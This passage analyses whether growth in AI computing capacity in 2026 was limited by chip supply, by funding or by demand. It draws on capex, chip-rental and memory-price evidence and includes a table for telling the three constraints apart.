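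The case that hardware supply is a tighter limit than money is that the biggest buyers couldn't turn their money into working hardware quickly enough. In October, Microsoft cut its planned 2026 capex by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Amazon said in April that it had nearly sold out of access to its Trainium2 chips and that customers had already reserved much of Trainium4, due the following year. Anthropic was mainly short of computers. Its customers ran into usage limits in the spring, but in October the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, according to Mowshowitz.

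Rental prices for existing chips and the market for new ones, taken together, are a better test of whether funding has become the constraint than a fall in capex alone. Companies also spend less when suppliers deliver late or customers lose interest.

| What binds | Rent for existing chips | New chips and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | well above the cost of owning them | sold out, with prices high or rising |
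| Funding | well above the cost of owning them | available, with makers cutting prices |
| Demand | at or below the cost of owning them | available, with makers cutting prices |

Chips can go unsold because money is short, even though a buyer could rent them out at a profit. They can also go unsold because demand is too weak for renting them out to be profitable, in which case investors are right to hold back.

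By this test, supply was the constraint in the spring of 2026. The H100 dates from 2022, and since chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, its rental price should fall by almost a quarter a year. Instead it rose by about 30%, and the memory makers sold out of stock. In November, contract prices for ordinary DRAM were still rising. The first clear sign that funding had become the constraint would be buyers cancelling orders for new chips because they could not borrow, while rental prices for old chips stayed high.
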